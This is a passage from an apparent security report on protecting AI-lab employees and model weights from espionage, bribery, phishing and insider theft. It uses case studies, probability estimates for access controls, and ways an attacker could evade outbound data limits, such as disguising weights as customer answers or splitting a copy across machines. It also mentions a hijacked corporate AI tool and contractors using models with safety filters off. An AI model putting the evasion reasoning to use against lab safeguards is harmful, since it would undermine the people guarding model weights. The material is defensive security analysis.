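The second insider case concerns spoken secrets. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 with trying to intercept conversations in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he installed a recorder behind a television on about 28 September, and OpenAI staff found it two days later. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one count under the federal wiretapping law, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and has not been tried.

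OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, and the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. Someone listening in could have learned about unpublished research and product plans without opening a file, so the limits on documents that might have stopped Ding would not have helped.

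AI played a larger part in this case than in Ding's. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes two alleged uses from the court documents. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, the engineer allegedly asked an OpenAI workplace assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Then, between 24 and 30 September, someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to a family member, who has not been charged, to help build and program the recorder. The company behind that chatbot is not publicly known. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from.

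The alleged questions to the workplace assistant are reconnaissance by an insider. In the past, an employee who wanted to know where important meetings took place had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. An assistant that can search calendars and room lists removes that small risk. But the questions would have been hard to recognise as a warning sign, because people ask about meeting rooms all the time. If each of the example lab's 5,000 staff asked one such question a week, the lab would log 260,000 a year. A filter that flagged only one in a thousand would still produce five alerts a week, nearly all about people booking meetings.

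The room had no camera when the device was found, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer nearby on ten days in September, by Gioino's count. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports about half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a second recording device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. According to the FBI, he also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia.

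The public evidence does not show what, if anything, he obtained. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card, and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not state what he meant to do with any recordings. Senior officials presented the arrest as a defence against foreign threats, but prosecutors have not charged him with working for a foreign government, and his nationality is not evidence that he did.

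Regular inspection of sensitive rooms is the control that best fits these facts. The time it takes depends on the number of rooms rather than the number of staff. A lab that spent 15 minutes on each of ten rooms every working day would need about 650 hours a year, or a third of one employee's time. Inspection limits the damage more than it prevents it, because a recorder installed after one morning's inspection can run until the next. A workplace assistant that answered questions about executive meetings only for people who attend or arrange them would have made the planning harder, but someone willing to walk around the building could still have done it.

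### Following staff to cafés and homes

In the most physical of the recent cases, US prosecutors charged a Russian man in November 2026 with acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of a defence technology company. The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The man allegedly found the work through the messaging service Telegram. According to Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*, he travelled from Turkey to Mexico in June 2026 and crossed illegally into the United States.

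His handlers gave him "target packages", profiles of particular employees, including an executive. Each listed the person's relatives, career history, home address, and supposed strengths and weaknesses. His task was to confirm these details in person. Prosecutors allege that he knocked on doors dressed as a food delivery driver to see who lived there, and all four addresses in his handlers' messages belonged to employees. He also photographed laptop screens at two cafés near the company's Palo Alto offices. On some assignments he carried a computer and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the court filings whether they obtained any.

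Martin does not mention AI, so this can't be counted as a case of AI-assisted targeting, although the profiles contain the kind of material that automated reconnaissance produces with little effort. A patient person with access to public records and leaked databases could have compiled the same packages, especially for a handful of people. How the handlers assessed strengths and weaknesses is not public. That would be the most interesting part to trace, because researchers have not shown that AI can do it well.

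The case gives a better idea of what human work costs. The man allegedly received three cash payments of $15,000 each. The $45,000 total is more than twice the $20,000 assumed earlier for one recruitment relationship, but it paid for several months of work against a number of people. A remote officer with a chatbot could not have done that work. The FBI sees the case as part of a growing Russian reliance on criminals and other "disposable agents", whose arrest does the intelligence service little harm.

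Investigators came across him because he was clumsy. He followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to lose him, until she called 911 and found a police car. Police traced him through his rental car, and Palantir gave them footage of the car outside the office on earlier days. He told police he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed his car and SIM card, left California on his handlers' orders and came back several weeks later. The FBI later found that he had used accounts in his own name to search for the company and for employees' home addresses.

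His excuse shows how easily a company or a police officer could mistake such an incident for a private matter. The woman's call and the company's saved camera footage mattered more than any technical control. A lab can make the café part of the operation less useful by keeping sensitive work off laptops in public places. It can do less about home addresses, which an agent can confirm by knocking on the door.

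The alleged Chinese intelligence approach to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, also centred on his private life. *Nvidia case highlights risks of alleged 'honeypot' schemes targeting executives* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang's admission about his private life led to a company investigation tied to alleged spying. A honeypot is a romantic relationship that someone starts or exploits to obtain secrets or material for blackmail. No court has tested the allegation, and it is not established that AI played any part or that Nvidia lost any secrets. A chief executive has wide access, and few people would dare to question him. Employees at any level are easier to pressure when they have a secret to keep, so a confidential way to tell the company about such a relationship, without automatic punishment, would help.

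### Borrowed identities

Two campaigns found by the security company Proofpoint relied on email. In 2024, a Chinese-speaking group wrote to fewer than ten people connected with one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. As Axios reported in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the senders posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file that supposedly gave more details but contained malware. This pretext suited people whose job includes helping users.

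The more recent group, which Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China, put more effort into its disguises. In February 2026, it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From July, it impersonated a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist, inviting experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Only later messages carried malware or tried to collect passwords. The group was after Microsoft 365 accounts, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). Access to those accounts would have exposed the victims' email and probably many of their documents.

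TA419 also targeted fewer than ten people. The choice of targets suggested to Proofpoint that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Proofpoint linked the group to China based on the group's malware, servers and targets. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking.

None of these targets needed access to model weights to be useful to the attackers. They wanted only the Anthropic employee's name, because an analyst would trust it. A lab's security team may never see a message sent in an employee's name, since it goes from an outside account to an outside recipient. In that case, the lab's best source of information is warnings from recipients. Recipients of suspicious emails, including the head of a university centre on technology and democracy, alerted the former White House official whose name the group had used.

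The evidence doesn't establish that the attackers used AI in these campaigns. Stan's account describes emails about AI sent to AI experts, but doesn't describe the attackers using AI themselves. The 2024 lure was also about an AI product. A language model could have written all of these messages, but so could a person who followed the field. The experiment by Heiding and colleagues suggested that a general invitation can work without much tailoring.

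The small numbers also fit poorly with the idea that AI leads attackers to approach everyone at once. A careful group might not need to. If each message had a one in five chance of fooling its recipient, nine messages would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, and nine people are less likely than 900 to alert a security company. Larger campaigns may also exist, and Proofpoint may have seen only part of this one, because a security company mostly sees its own customers' email.

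The most important controls are a login method that gives a fake page nothing reusable and a habit of checking unexpected requests through a known contact. The login method would have protected the accounts, but it would not have stopped the malware or the conversation. An analyst who answered the February email in good faith might have revealed something useful before being asked for a password.

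### Bribery and a hijacked tool in finance

Cryptocurrency companies have faced well-organised thieves for longer than AI labs have, and two recent cases show routes that could work against a lab. In May 2025, the US exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded a ransom, but Coinbase refused to pay and instead offered a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

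The agents had no access to the keys that control customers' funds, but their job required them to open customer records, and that was all the criminals needed. In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase had detected some agents opening records without a business reason and dismissed them, but they had already taken the data. An AI lab's closest equivalent may be a contractor who handles user complaints or resets accounts. At the example lab, such a person might be among the 4,500 staff who see no sensitive research, and a small bribe could be worth more to them than to a researcher with a large salary and shares in the company. A cap on how many records each agent can open would limit how much data a bribe could buy from any of them.

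Coinbase's account of the bribery does not depend on AI, but the October 2026 theft from Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, did involve it. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

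Segal's point implies that limiting what the tool could do without a person's approval comes before better phishing filters or training. Those would not have removed whatever powers the company had given the tool. An AI agent that can read internal systems or run commands is in some respects another access holder, and it will not become suspicious of odd requests. Limits on the tool would apply whether the instructions came from a deceived employee, a dishonest one or an intruder using a stolen account.

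A lab's loss may be harder to notice than Binance's. The owner of stolen cryptocurrency can see that it is gone, but a lab whose weights or research notes have been copied still has the originals and may have no reason to investigate.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | How the attacker gained or sought access | Part played by AI | What was lost | How it came to light | Control most likely to have mattered |
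|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Engineer copied documents while seeking work in China | None reported in the theft | Thousands of pages of trade secrets | Tip from outside, after Google had closed an inquiry | Smaller groups with access, no uploads to personal accounts |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Engineer hid a recorder in a meeting room | Workplace assistant to study rooms, chatbot to help build the device | No recording recovered, no sign that weights left | Staff found the device | Inspection of sensitive rooms |
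| Palantir, 2026 (alleged) | Paid agent watched staff at cafés and homes | None reported | Unknown | Employee called the police | Fast reporting, no sensitive work in public |
| Nvidia, 2026 (alleged) | Personal relationship | Not established | Not established | Followed the chief executive's own admission | Confidential disclosure |
| TA419, 2026 | Emails in the names of real experts | Subject of the emails, use by attackers not established | Not established | Proofpoint's research, with some recipients suspicious | Phishing-resistant login, checks through a known contact |
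| AI organisation, 2024 | Malware in a fake user complaint | Subject of the email, use by attackers not established | Not established | Proofpoint's research | Safe handling of attachments |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Bribes to support agents | None reported | Customers' personal data | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | Limits on records each agent can open |
| Binance, 2026 | Sham job interviews and a hijacked tool | The company's own AI tool | Cryptocurrency | The money was gone | Limits on what AI tools can do alone |

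Only two of the eight cases have specific evidence of AI use, and in one of them it is still an allegation. In both, an AI tool inside the target company helped the attacker. This danger differs from the one described earlier, in which attackers use AI to profile staff and write to them. The best evidence for that earlier danger still comes from experiments and from AI companies that caught attackers using their models. The lack of specific evidence in the other six cases is only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use AI, because victims and prosecutors may never see how an attacker used a model.

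The cases also suggest that more than one kind of person needs protection, since they involve engineers, a chief executive, support agents and policy analysts who worked for other organisations. A system that monitored only large file transfers would have missed two of the routes, the recorder and the surveillance at cafés.

These cases also don't show how often such attacks happen. The table contains two insiders at AI developers, one convicted and one charged. If one in five such thefts came to light, there would be about ten in total, and if only one in fifty did, there would be about a hundred. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and both assume that the pending charge is correct.

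The missing cases probably involve more careful people than the known ones. Ding advertised his knowledge on a public stage, and the man accused over Palantir ran a red light while following someone. The judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in a ruling summarised in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for months without Google noticing. A careful insider who memorised a training method and explained it over dinner would leave no upload to find, and would be unlikely to appear in a table like this. Defenders can therefore learn more from the known cases about which defences failed against careless people than about which would stop a skilled one.

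## Listing who needs protection and reducing what outsiders can learn

A lab cannot protect its access holders until it knows who they are, and seniority is a poor guide to who has access. Criminals bribed Coinbase support agents who had no access to customers' funds, and executives' assistants could reserve the OpenAI meeting room where staff found a recorder.

The lab lists people by what they can access, ranks them, checks, with their consent, what an outsider could find out about them, and removes what it can. It then repeats these steps, because people change jobs and deleted data comes back.

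### Who belongs on the list

A lab can best identify who needs protection by starting with its systems rather than its organisation chart. For each place that holds weights, research code or internal papers, the lab asks who can open it, copy from it or let someone else in. The last group includes administrators who never open a model file but could give themselves permission to, and the people who reset lost passwords.

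Executive assistants often read an executive's email and calendar, so they may see nearly as much as the executive. Contractors are easy to miss because another company employs them and the staff directory may leave them out. People who left recently have lost their accounts but still remember the training methods, and some are describing their old work to new employers. How long they stay on the list depends on how quickly that knowledge goes out of date. The list should also name the person responsible for each AI agent that can reach the same systems, since the thieves at Binance hijacked one of the company's own tools.

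### Ranking by access and visibility

For each person, the lab records the most they could give away alone and how easily an outsider could connect them with that access. Access should count for more. In the earlier cost example, a successful attack on someone who can reach the weights was worth 20 times as much as one on someone who sees only sensitive research. To be as great a risk as an unknown engineer with access to the weights, a famous researcher without it would have to attract 20 times as many attempts that were equally likely to succeed. That is less likely now that attackers have the resources to study both.

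Visibility is still useful for deciding what help someone needs. A well-known researcher will hear from many strangers who have good reasons to write, and needs a quick way to check who they are. An obscure administrator may only need a vaguer job profile.

The ranking measures employees' exposure, not their loyalty, so it should not include nationality. An employee whose relatives live in a country where the government might threaten them may well want extra help, and should be able to ask for it without hurting their standing at the lab.

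### Auditing what an outsider could find

An exposure audit is a search that starts with only a person's name and employer. A security team member or contractor spends a fixed time looking for anything that would help an attacker work out what the person has access to, write to them convincingly or find their home.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What the lab or employee can change | What remains |
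|---|---|---|---|
| Author lists | Who worked on which model, and with whom | List names alphabetically instead of by team | Papers already published |
| Job profiles | Team, tools, length of service | Use a general title and leave out internal systems | Copies that others saved |
| Conference talks | Expertise, face, voice, travel dates | Announce travel afterwards | Recordings |
| Code repositories | Email addresses, working hours, names of internal tools | Separate work and personal accounts | Old versions and other people's copies |
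| Data brokers | Home address, phone number, relatives | Request deletion, then check again | Brokers that ignore requests, public records |
| Breached records | Passwords, old addresses, private details | Change passwords and phone numbers | Facts that nobody can change |
| Relatives' accounts | Home, school, holidays, the employee's job | Explain the risk and offer help | Whatever the relatives prefer to keep |

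A single piece of public information often reveals little. An author list might contain 300 names, but combining it with a job profile that mentions "inference infrastructure" and a public code contribution to a storage tool could suggest which of the 300 people can access the weights. The audit should therefore record such combinations as well as single items.

Consent matters because the search will also turn up health problems, political views and family quarrels. The file would resemble the "target packages" in the Palantir case. The employee should agree to the scope and see the results first, and the lab should keep only a note of what it has fixed. An auditor shouldn't try to unmask anonymous accounts unless the employee asks, even though an attacker with an AI agent might. Employees who fear consequences won't disclose the accounts that could be used against them.

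An AI agent could run the searches for all 5,000 staff for at most $20,000, by the earlier estimate. The larger cost is the staff time needed to check the results and discuss them with each person. If that takes two hours a person, one round takes 100 hours for the 50 people who can reach weights, 1,000 for the 500 who see sensitive research, and 10,000 for everyone, which is more than five employees work in a year. Auditing the 50 twice a year and the other 450 once would take 1,100 hours. The remaining staff could audit themselves with a checklist.

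### How much removal services remove

Removing home addresses from the web deserves the most effort. The man accused in the Palantir case allegedly went door to door to confirm addresses, and removing them does not harm a researcher's career. Many addresses appear on people-search sites, which are data brokers that combine public records and commercial data into profiles of named people.

*Data Defense*, published in 2024 by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes a test of seven paid services that promise to remove such profiles. The 32 volunteers lived in California and New York. Each service handled removals for four of them, and the researchers filled in the opt-out forms by hand for the remaining four. The researchers then checked 13 people-search sites after a week, a month and four months.

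The services removed 117 of 332 profiles of 28 volunteers, or 35 per cent. That left an average of between seven and eight profiles per person, and no volunteer disappeared from all 13 sites. Price was a poor guide to how much a service removed. Optery removed 68 per cent for $249 a year and EasyOptOuts 65 per cent for $19.99, while Confidently charged $120 and removed 4 per cent. The tables show that opting out by hand removed about 70 per cent, but the text reports 36 of 47 profiles, which would be 77 per cent.

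Optery called the study poorly designed and its conclusions misleading. Optery has a commercial interest, but the design did put the services at some disadvantage. A diligent customer would have given them previous addresses and answered their follow-up questions, and the researchers did neither. On the other hand, the researchers did not check again after a profile disappeared, so any that came back still counted as removed. The study also used only four people per service.

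Even a good removal rate leaves most people findable, because an attacker who wants an address needs only one correct profile. The volunteers had about 12 profiles each. If each profile has a 70 per cent chance of removal, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 are removed is 1.4 per cent. If each profile's chance is 90 per cent, the figure rises to 28 per cent.

A newer test supports this. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 people, mostly students, each used one of four services for 30 days. The services' own status reports showed success for an average of 48.2 per cent of each person's records, ranging from 23.4 per cent at Kanary to 76.6 per cent at Incogni. "Success" included cases where the broker held no record of the person. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed that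 the deletions reported for their own records were real.

The same study also raised doubts about whose data the services were deleting. Its 25 participants recognised only 41.1 per cent of the records found for them as their own. Another 30.7 per cent described someone else, and participants could not tell whose the rest were. A report of 200 successful removals may therefore include many records about strangers with similar names. Neither study measured whether removal makes a determined attacker's search harder, which is what a lab most wants to know.

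California now offers a free alternative, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026 and sends a resident's request to every registered data broker. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reports that more than 600 brokers receive the requests, which repeat every 45 days. More than 300,000 people were waiting for deletions at the first enforcement deadline on 1 August, according to *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

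For staff in San Francisco, DROP is the obvious first step, but it reaches only registered brokers. He and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5,000 brokers, and 71.7 per cent of those that removal services covered were on none of four states' registers. Penalties for failing to register are also small. One Virginia broker that missed the deadline agreed to pay $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. In the Consumer Reports test, which was done before DROP existed, strong state law did not visibly help, as Californians had slightly fewer of their profiles removed than New Yorkers.

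A removal service also holds its customers' names, email addresses and often home addresses, and several services' privacy policies allow them to pass customers' data to a buyer of the business. If a lab subscribes only the 50 people in its most sensitive roles, anyone who steals the service's customer list learns who they are. Subscribing all 5,000 staff to the $19.99 service would cost about $100,000 a year and hide the 50 among everyone else.

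### Exposure that nobody can undo

In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation files from the Office of Personnel Management. The files included fingerprints and the forms on which applicants for security clearances list relatives, past addresses, foreign contacts and money troubles. US officials linked the theft to China.

A deletion request can't remove a copy held by a foreign intelligence service, and people can't change their fingerprints, siblings or past debts the way they can change a password or phone number. Some AI lab staff previously worked for government or the military, so the stolen files may already describe them. For these people, whoever runs the audit should assume that an attacker knows what is in their file and focus on how it could be used. Employees who know that a brother's name was in the file are less likely to be persuaded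 by a sudden message about his business. A lab that collects similar files to vet its own staff creates the same danger, and the best protection is to collect less information and delete it sooner.

### Advice about fake recruiters

Since much information about staff will stay public, governments also try to change how people respond to strangers. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the FBI and the security services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, describes how Chinese military intelligence recruits through job sites. Officers or their helpers pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for analysts. They then rank the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information, using résumés that provide much of what the officers would otherwise have to research.

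Interviews take place online, and the recruiter hides their identity. The tasks then escalate much as Rozhavsky described, and the recruiter usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Writers earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met. The bulletin addresses government and military staff and does not mention AI labs, but a paid report on "trends in model training" would fit the pattern.

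CPNI's *Think before you link*, part of a British campaign of the same name, lists among the targets people in companies or universities who say online that they have access to commercially sensitive technology or research. NPSA's *Think before you link* sets out four steps for staff: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager and remove the contact. The FBI's version, *Think Before You Link*, adds that people should accept only contacts whom they know or whose identity they have verified.

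Staff can take these precautions and still keep public profiles. In NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, the head of New Zealand's security service says that people can keep using networking sites but should not advertise a clearance or sensitive government work. Similarly, a lab employee's profile could say "software engineer" without mentioning work on the system that stores the weights.

Evidence that the advice changes behaviour is thin. The Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reported over 85,000 views for one advertising run, but that figure doesn't show how many people then refused a fake recruiter. Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025), in *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, surveyed 2,000 British professionals and judged a quarter of them ill-prepared because they did not check connection requests or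 accepted risky ones. That shows a need for better advice, but the survey did not compare people who had seen the campaign with people who had not.

For *DeepPhish*, Mink, Luo and colleagues asked 286 people to imagine that their company had just merged with another and to judge LinkedIn profiles of supposed new colleagues. Warnings and training made participants less likely to accept computer-generated profiles, but at best 43 per cent still accepted. Training also led some participants to call genuine profiles fake. The training taught people to look for flaws such as malformed faces and clumsy text. Current models make far fewer of these mistakes, so it probably helps less now.

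Practice seems to work better than slides for teaching staff to report malicious messages. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024) randomly assigned 72 staff of MITRE, a US non-profit that does national security research, to read slides or to practise for five weeks with feedback. They then sent both groups disguised test messages for a year, including some harmless networking invitations. The group that had practised reported more of the malicious messages, and the advantage lasted up to 12 months. The trial did not measure whether people gave away secrets. Its recruitment notices sought active networkers, who are the people a lab most needs to train, but volunteers are probably keener than average.

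### What secrecy costs

Researchers build careers on papers, talks and public code. A lab that banned all three would lose people to rivals, and those who stayed would find it harder to get their next job. Even a missing LinkedIn profile can now make a candidate look untrustworthy, according to Indicator's *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed*. A job advert too vague to reveal anything about a team's systems may also fail to attract anyone who understands them.

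The least disruptive compromise is to let staff remain publicly visible but hide what each person can access. A researcher's reputation rests on ideas and results, and gains little from the public knowing which storage system they can log in to. Administrators need even less publicity. Job adverts can describe skills and leave the names of internal tools for the interview.

The internal list of access holders needs the same care, because an attacker who had it would not need to search for targets. It should be kept in its own compartment, open only to a few named people, with a log of who reads it. Much of the same information is also in mailing lists, calendar invitations and permission groups with names like "weights-admin". If any of the 5,000 staff can ask the workplace assistant who belongs to that group, restricting access to the list achieves little. An outsider might also get this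 information through a small request, like Burkett's first one, for an internal telephone directory.

### How much harder an attacker's work becomes

Reducing exposure will rarely make a person too expensive to study. Suppose a thorough clean-up raises the cost of research from $4 to $40 a person. In the earlier example, the attacker expected to gain $50 from each of the 4,500 staff who see nothing sensitive, so all 5,000 staff would still be worth studying. Deleting a few broker profiles will not raise the cost above $500 for each of the 450 who see sensitive research but can't reach weights, or above $10,000 for each of the 50 who can, which is what it would take to deter the attacker from studying them.

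The benefit is larger when the attacker needs people to do the later work. Suppose an intelligence service has enough officers to build five relationships. If public traces identify the 50 people who can reach the weights, all five relationships can be with people who have access. If the traces only narrow the field to the 500 who see sensitive research, five random choices will include an average of 0.5 people with access to the weights. If the traces don't narrow the field of 5,000 at all, the average falls to 0.05. Hiding who has access could make such a service a hundred times less effective at reaching the weights through recruitment, though a few careless job profiles would undo much of that.

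Reducing what outsiders can learn does not protect against phishing in the same way, because an attacker can write to all 5,000 employees without knowing which 50 matter. It also does not stop an employee who volunteers to help an attacker. The lab should assume that someone will eventually identify the 50, and limit what any one of them could hand over.

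## Limiting what one person can take

A lab can make one compromised employee less useful to an attacker by giving fewer people access, granting it for less time, and requiring them to act in pairs. It can also slow the flow of data out of its systems and divide up its research so that hardly anyone sees all of it. These measures restrict what an account can do, so they work in much the same way whether the attacker bribed, threatened or deceived the account's owner.

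### Fewer people, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person and each program only the access their work requires. A lab starts by closing every store of weights, code and research notes to everyone. It then lists the tasks in each role, grants the access those tasks require, and repeats this when people change jobs or projects end.

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given access holder within a year, by any method. The chance of at least one compromise among *n* people is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is assumed to be 0.1 per cent, the results match the earlier leak calculation, at about 5 per cent for 50 people, 39 per cent for 500 and 99 per cent for 5,000. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but when the total risk is small, halving the group roughly halves the risk. At the assumed 0.1 per cent, cutting the group from 50 to 25 lowers the risk from 4.9 to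 2.5 per cent.

Access often spreads because sharing is convenient. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain the weights or critical details of its models. The shared repository's size and disorder may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

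A short access list tends to grow. People who change teams keep their old permissions, because removing permissions might break something and nobody complains about having too much access. If the example lab forgets to remove five people a year, its list grows from 50 people to 75 in five years, and the yearly risk rises to 7.2 per cent.

People can also gain access that a correct list doesn't show. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an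 outside tip, and nobody took any weights. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, so a review of named employees and their roles would not have revealed the misuse.

Temporary access reduces the hours in which a stolen account is useful. An engineer who has to repair a weights server requests access to that server, gives a reason, and receives a permission that expires after, for example, two hours. The engineer uses an ordinary account for all other work. Ten such sessions a month total 20 hours out of about 730, so a thief who tries the stolen account at a random moment has less than a 3 per cent chance of being able to reach the weights.

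An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait until the engineer next has temporary access, and a dishonest engineer can ask for it. Staff also get around short-lived permissions, for example by renewing them automatically or using an emergency account that never expires. Temporary access protects much better when engineers can't grant it to themselves.

### Requiring a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company limits each employee's access to its model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a security key (a small physical device that proves who they are) and writes a justification. A second person has to authorise the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. A thief with one employee's account cannot access the weights without persuading or compromising someone else.

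Suppose that any two of the example lab's 50 access holders can open the weights together. An attacker now needs at least two compromises in the same year. To find the chance of that, subtract the chance of no compromise and the chance of exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ − 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12 per cent

This is about a fortieth of the risk when each person can act alone. The rule helps far less in a large group, because someone else in it has probably been compromised too. The chance that at least two people are compromised is 9 per cent in a group of 500 and 96 per cent in a group of 5,000.

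The calculation also assumes that one compromise doesn't make another more likely. A manager shared by two employees can break this assumption by telling one to make a request and the other to approve it. Both may comply because the instruction looks normal. A stolen administrator's account can be worse, because the thief may be able to add a false approver, replace someone's security key or switch the rule off.

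| Arrangement at the example lab | Yearly chance that an attacker can open the weights |
|---|---|
| Each of the 50 can act alone | 4.9% |
| Any two must act together, with independent compromises | 0.12% |
| The same, but one administrator account can switch the rule off | 0.22% |
| The same, but ten administrator accounts can switch it off | 1.1% |
| The same, but any of five managers can get two people to act | 0.6% |
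| The same, but an honest colleague approves one malicious request in ten | 0.6% |

The lower four rows each add one weakness to the two-person rule, with the same 0.1 per cent chance of compromise for each manager or administrator account as for any other account. With ten administrator accounts, most of the risk comes from administrators who never ask to open the weights. The lab should therefore also require two people to change the approval rule, and choose approvers who do not report to the requester's manager.

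Careless approval is harder to prevent. If each of the 50 makes one request every working day, colleagues approve about 12,000 a year. Because almost all are genuine, colleagues will probably stop reading the justifications. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a year, or half of one employee's working time. The table also assumes the thief asks only once. A thief who asks ten colleagues in turn, each with a one in ten chance of agreeing, succeeds 65 per cent of the time. A refused request should go to the security team, so that the thief cannot quietly try the next person.

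A small group of approvers reduces the risk further. If only five of the 50 people can approve requests and the other 45 can make them, the chance that an attacker succeeds with both a requester and an approver falls to about 0.02 per cent. But those five become obvious targets, and urgent work can stop when they are away. If a lab adds an emergency bypass to avoid such delays, it needs to guard the bypass at least as well as the weights.

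### Slowing the copy down

Two dishonest employees, or someone using a stolen administrator account, could still start copying a model. A limit on the rate of outgoing data determines how long the copy takes. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days to send at one megabit (a million bits) per second and about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second.

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of spotting it each day, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching the 93-day copy and about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching the 2.2-hour copy. In May 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary, but expected to make them tight enough that even a thief who had already broken deep into its systems would struggle to finish unnoticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data normally leaves its systems. It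 thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

A thief can defeat a badly designed limit in several ways. If the limit applies separately to each machine, ten machines can send the model in nine days. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take 23 days from one machine and might still work well enough. Servers that answer customers have to send a lot of data, so a thief could also disguise the model as answers. A group of servers writing 10,000 answers at once, at 300 bytes per second each, sends 24 megabits per second. At that rate, the model could leave in under four days. The lab therefore needs a limit on total traffic and a way to check that outgoing answers match real customer requests.

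Network limits also don't stop someone from removing a disk. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, argues that Claude's availability through Google, Amazon and Microsoft implies that its weights are stored in many ordinary data centres. It also argues that Anthropic is unlikely to know who has had physical access to each machine. These claims are inferred from where the models are sold, not from an inspection, and Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Even so, a count of the people with access should include any outside technician who could copy the weights.

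Limits on outgoing data barely protect insights. A training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, is two megabytes and could be sent in 16 seconds at one megabit per second. The 14,000 pages that Ding uploaded from Google would take less than six minutes at the same rate as plain text. A paragraph explaining a new method would take a few thousandths of a second. Any limit strict enough to stop that paragraph would also stop email, and an employee could remember the method without sending anything.

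### Dividing up what people know

A lab can limit how much of its work each researcher learns, though it can't stop researchers from remembering their own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for insights. A compartment is a body of information open only to a named list of people. To create one, a lab decides which techniques belong together, names an owner and writes the access list, which the login system enforces. Anyone not on the list who needs something asks the owner, who can release a summary instead of the full document.

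At the example lab, 500 people see sensitive research. If all of them can see everything, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance each year of compromising someone who can reveal all of it. If the lab divides them into ten compartments of 50, the chance of at least one compromise stays at 39 per cent, but the chance that any given compartment is exposed falls to 4.9 per cent. The gain shrinks quickly when people belong to several compartments. If each researcher is in three of the ten, each compartment has 150 members and a 14 per cent chance of exposure.

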